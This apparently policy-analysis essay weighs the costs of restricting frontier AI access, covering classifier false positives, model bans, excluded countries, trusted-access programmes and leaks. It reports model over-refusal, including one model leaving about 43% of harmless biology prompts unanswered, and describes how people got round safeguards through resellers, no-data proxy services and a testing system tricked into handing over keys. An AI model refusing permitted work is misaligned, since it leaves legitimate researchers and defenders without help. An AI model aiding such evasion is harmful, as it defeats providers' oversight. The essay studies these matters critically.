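Restrictions most visibly burden people whose legitimate work looks dangerous, such as the programmers affected by the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that the model was too restrictive. It reports no false positive rate for the new classifier, so readers can't judge how much work the classifier disrupted.

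Published false positive and refusal rates vary widely. Constitutional Classifiers++ would have refused 0.05% of Anthropic's real traffic, whereas one Anthropic model did not answer about 43% of SecureBio's harmless biology prompts in early November. The first figure covers requests on all topics, while the second covers only biology.

A filter that blocks few requests overall can still block a large share of a small group's requests. If a filter blocks 0.05% of a million requests, it blocks 500. If all 500 come from security professionals who sent 5,000 requests between them, the filter blocks a tenth of their requests.

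Withdrawing a model harms defenders more than filtering it does. Bloomberg Government reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations shortly before the government's order in June. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said many companies had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that the order left them less time to prepare. Even the first organisations to regain access had lost two weeks, more than a tenth of a four-month head start.

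Gloster also warned that broad limits on foreign nationals could divide security teams, slow patching and push people into "less transparent channels". Attackers face no such limits. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the NCSC's David Chismon argued in September that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers.

### Researchers and people in excluded countries

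Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so scientists there can lose access whatever their intentions. Anthropic found about 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had military uses.

As part of a state-supported programme, one researcher was using Claude to study animal venoms in search of new painkillers and antidepressants. The same work could have helped someone design paralysing toxins. Anthropic banned the account for getting around its regional restrictions. The company says it doesn't claim the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

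People who buy access on the black market face further risks. One group claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but secretly used a different model and stole its customers' login details. Other resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers. Some buyers are criminals, but a student in an excluded country could lose private data in the same way.

Researchers in supported countries can also lose their accounts, since testing a model for jailbreaks without permission usually breaks the provider's usage policy. The study of 832 banned accounts covers only those Anthropic considers malicious, so it can't show how many honest researchers the company bans by mistake.

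### Small organisations

Trusted access is easiest to get for organisations with staff to apply for it and a record the provider can check. *The AI cyber wars are hotting up*, an article from the accountancy body ICAEW, reports that OpenAI has given UK banks access to its specialist model GPT-5.5 Cyber. It also describes schools and healthcare organisations as heavily targeted by criminals. Many of these organisations have far less money for security than a bank.

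Smaller organisations can benefit without getting access themselves. OpenAI's Daybreak programme helps find and fix flaws in open-source software, which a school may use without knowing. But the school still has to install the update, and this kind of help doesn't find mistakes in the school's own network.

### Privacy

Anthropic's threat report gives some support to its rule of keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. The platform serving virologists hid its users' conversations by accessing Claude through a service that stored no data. After the ban, the platform's customers kept reaching Claude through similar services.

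The same report shows why some customers object. A researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme wrote progress reports with Claude, and Anthropic later used them in its investigation. The company says that secrets disclosed this way can provide valuable defensive information. A drug company with no bad intentions might be alarmed by how much a provider could learn about its unpublished research.

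### Can providers reduce these costs?

A visible fallback to a weaker model is the least disruptive remedy. Programmers learn that a filter has stopped them, and they can often finish routine work with the weaker model. Users with difficult problems lose more, because the weaker model may not be able to help them. A fallback model can also be useful enough to cause concern. In one of Anthropic's cases, a reseller's customer used Opus 5, which by August was the fallback for Fable 5, to draft in about an hour an entire grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system.

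Trusted access is better suited to difficult work, at least for people who can join a programme. Anthropic concluded from its toxin cases that such programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

The scientists in those cases, however, worked for real institutions, and some had state support. An identity check would have confirmed who they were, but not what their governments might do with the research. Providers would still have to decide which institutions to trust, and they may exclude many honest scientists as a result.

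### When restricted programmes leak

Restricted programmes attract thieves because they offer something ordinary accounts don't. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. The group first tricked an AI supplier's testing system into handing over keys, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days.

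Albergotti reported that a group linked to China was suspected of having accessed Mythos. This would be a more serious leak, but it remains unconfirmed. Anthropic's September report mentions no misuse of Mythos models, though an intruder might have gone unnoticed or used the model for work that looked legitimate.

Adding partners to a trusted programme can help more defenders, but it also makes a leak more likely. As an illustration, if each partner had a 1% chance of losing control of its access in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 18% with 20 partners and about 78% with 150.

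The programme still has some value after a leak. Once a provider notices a stolen account, it can cut off access, which it can't do with a downloaded model. Far fewer people can use one leaked account than a model on general sale, and a small group is easier to monitor. But in several ordinary cases stolen keys worked for weeks, which would be long enough to find many software flaws with a model like Mythos.

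### What would show that restrictions work?

Providers could start by publishing how many banned operators return within a month and how long they take. Anthropic's account of the virology platform includes this information for one operator. The return rate for all the operators Anthropic investigates would show whether bans usually stop them or only delay them.

Counting misuse on one company's models isn't enough to show whether access restrictions reduce misuse overall. If 50 attackers leave Claude for an open-weight model, Anthropic will count less misuse, but the attackers' victims may be no safer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of their work.

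Measuring the effect on victims would require AI providers to combine their records with reports of real attacks. Investigators would note which model an attacker used, whether the access was stolen, and whether the attacker had first tried a more restricted model. Agencies such as the NCSC see the damage but may not be able to identify the model, while providers often don't know what happens after the requests they see. Anthropic already shares some findings with governments and other AI companies, so some of this evidence may exist privately.

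A better test might be possible if a provider introduced an identity check in some countries several months before others. Researchers could then compare AI-assisted attacks by people in the two groups of countries. They would have to look for attackers moving to other models or borrowing foreign accounts, or they would mistake displacement for a real reduction. Criminals also hide their locations, which would make a small effect hard to detect.
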